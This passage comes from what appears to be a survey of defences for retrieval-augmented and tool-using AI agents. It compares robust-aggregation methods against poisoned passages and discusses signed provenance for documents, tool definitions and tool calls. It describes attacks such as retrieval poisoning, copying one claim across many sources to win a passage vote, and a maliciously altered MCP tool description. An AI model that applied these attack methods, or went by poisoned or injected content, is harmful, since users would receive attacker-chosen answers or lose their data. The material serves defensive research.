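1 poisoned passage:    C(7,3) / C(8,3) = 35/56 ≈ 63% clean
2 poisoned passages:   C(6,3) / C(8,3) = 20/56 ≈ 36% clean
```

The guarantee therefore no longer holds once two of the eight passages are poisoned. The main tests poisoned 20% of them, or 1.6 passages. If the researchers rounded that up to two, the guarantee didn't cover those tests, although the method still performed well in them.

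*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how adding each passage to the question changes the internal state of a separate encoder. It then discards the passages whose effect differs most from that of the others. The paper proves that this removes all the poisoned passages if they are in the minority and their effects are distinct enough. In tests with ten passages, the attacker's answer became more common than the right one once four or more were poisoned.

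All three studies compared their method with RobustRAG on Mistral-7B, using questions from Natural Questions. Shen and colleagues planted an instruction in either the first or the last of ten documents, while the other two teams used false passages from PoisonedRAG:

| Study | Defence | Correct, no attack | Correct, under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | None | 56% | 14–40% | – |
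| | RobustRAG | 46% | 44% | – |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 60% | 55–58% | – |
| Tan and colleagues | None | 61% | 26% | 46% |
| | RobustRAG | 67% | 66% | 9% |
| | PRA-RAG | 60% | 62% | 1% |
| Quan and colleagues | None | 71% | 53% | 40% |
| | RobustRAG | 64% | 69% | 11% |
| | RAGSentinel | 69% | 63% | 4% |

The two 2026 methods produced the attacker's answer less often than RobustRAG, but they also gave slightly fewer correct answers under attack. Differences of four to six points are small in tests of this size (Quan and colleagues used 100 questions per dataset). Still, avoiding the attacker's answer does little for the user if the answer is wrong anyway.

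Passages often share a source, but every method here treats them as independent. Ten websites may copy the same press release, and an agent's memory may hold several entries derived from one planted text. An attacker who can publish the same claim in six places can win a vote among ten passages. To count sources instead of copies, the software needs a record of where each passage came from.

### What a signature can prove

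Provenance is easier to rely on when the issuer signs the content. The issuer uses a secret key to compute a signature from the content. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed the content and that nobody has changed it since. If the plumber signs his bill, a fraudster can't change the account number without invalidating the signature. But a signature is also valid if the plumber mistyped the number before signing, or if a thief signed with his key. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), which presents a prototype for signing what agents produce, acknowledges that its checks establish integrity and origin, not whether the content is safe.

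Some documents and media are already signed. C2PA is a standard for signed records, embedded in a file, that list what made the file and how it has changed. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that OpenAI puts such records in images from its DALL·E 3 model. For database records, Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues propose a signed link from each entry to the event that created or last changed it, such as an approved code change. Nobody had built these links for their graph, but an attacker who falsely marked a function as reviewed wouldn't be able to produce a valid one.

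Developers also sign the software that provides tools. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes signing the tool definitions too and keeping a log of every version. The log would have exposed the changed description in the WhatsApp demonstration. The signature alone wouldn't have, because the malicious server could have signed the new description as well. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) similarly points out that a tool whose code is properly signed can do its advertised job and still leak the user's data.

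Support for signing tool calls varies between providers. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 models attach signatures to their calls, and Gemini 3 Pro rejects the next request if a required signature is missing. Amazon's Bedrock service logs activity but doesn't sign each call. Google's signatures let the provider confirm that a call in the history is genuine, but outsiders still have no specified method for verifying calls. A signature on a call also doesn't show whether the tool's answer was right.

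*Agentic AI Defense* (2026) describes a signed field that an MCP server adds to a tool's results. Software checks the server's records before the agent takes a critical action, such as making a payment or sending an email. The defense focuses on tools that extract hidden or encoded text, and developers have to list those tools and the critical actions in advance.

*Epistemic Guard* (November 2026), a software package, extends the idea to memory. It issues a signed receipt for each tool call, with a fingerprint of the output, and uses separate categories for what the user said, what a tool verified and what the agent inferred. It cannot sign the model's own prose or untrusted text from a tool, so an agent that guessed which plan a customer was on could save the guess only as an inference. But if the tool returned the wrong plan, the receipt would record the mistake.

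Showing these labels to the model may not help much, because labels barely protected the models in experiments by Yang and colleagues and by Bronder. The surrounding software would have to act on the labels itself, for example by refusing to use a new account number until an independent record confirms it. This rule could catch both a forged email and a typing error, but it would also delay the plumber's payment if he really had changed banks.
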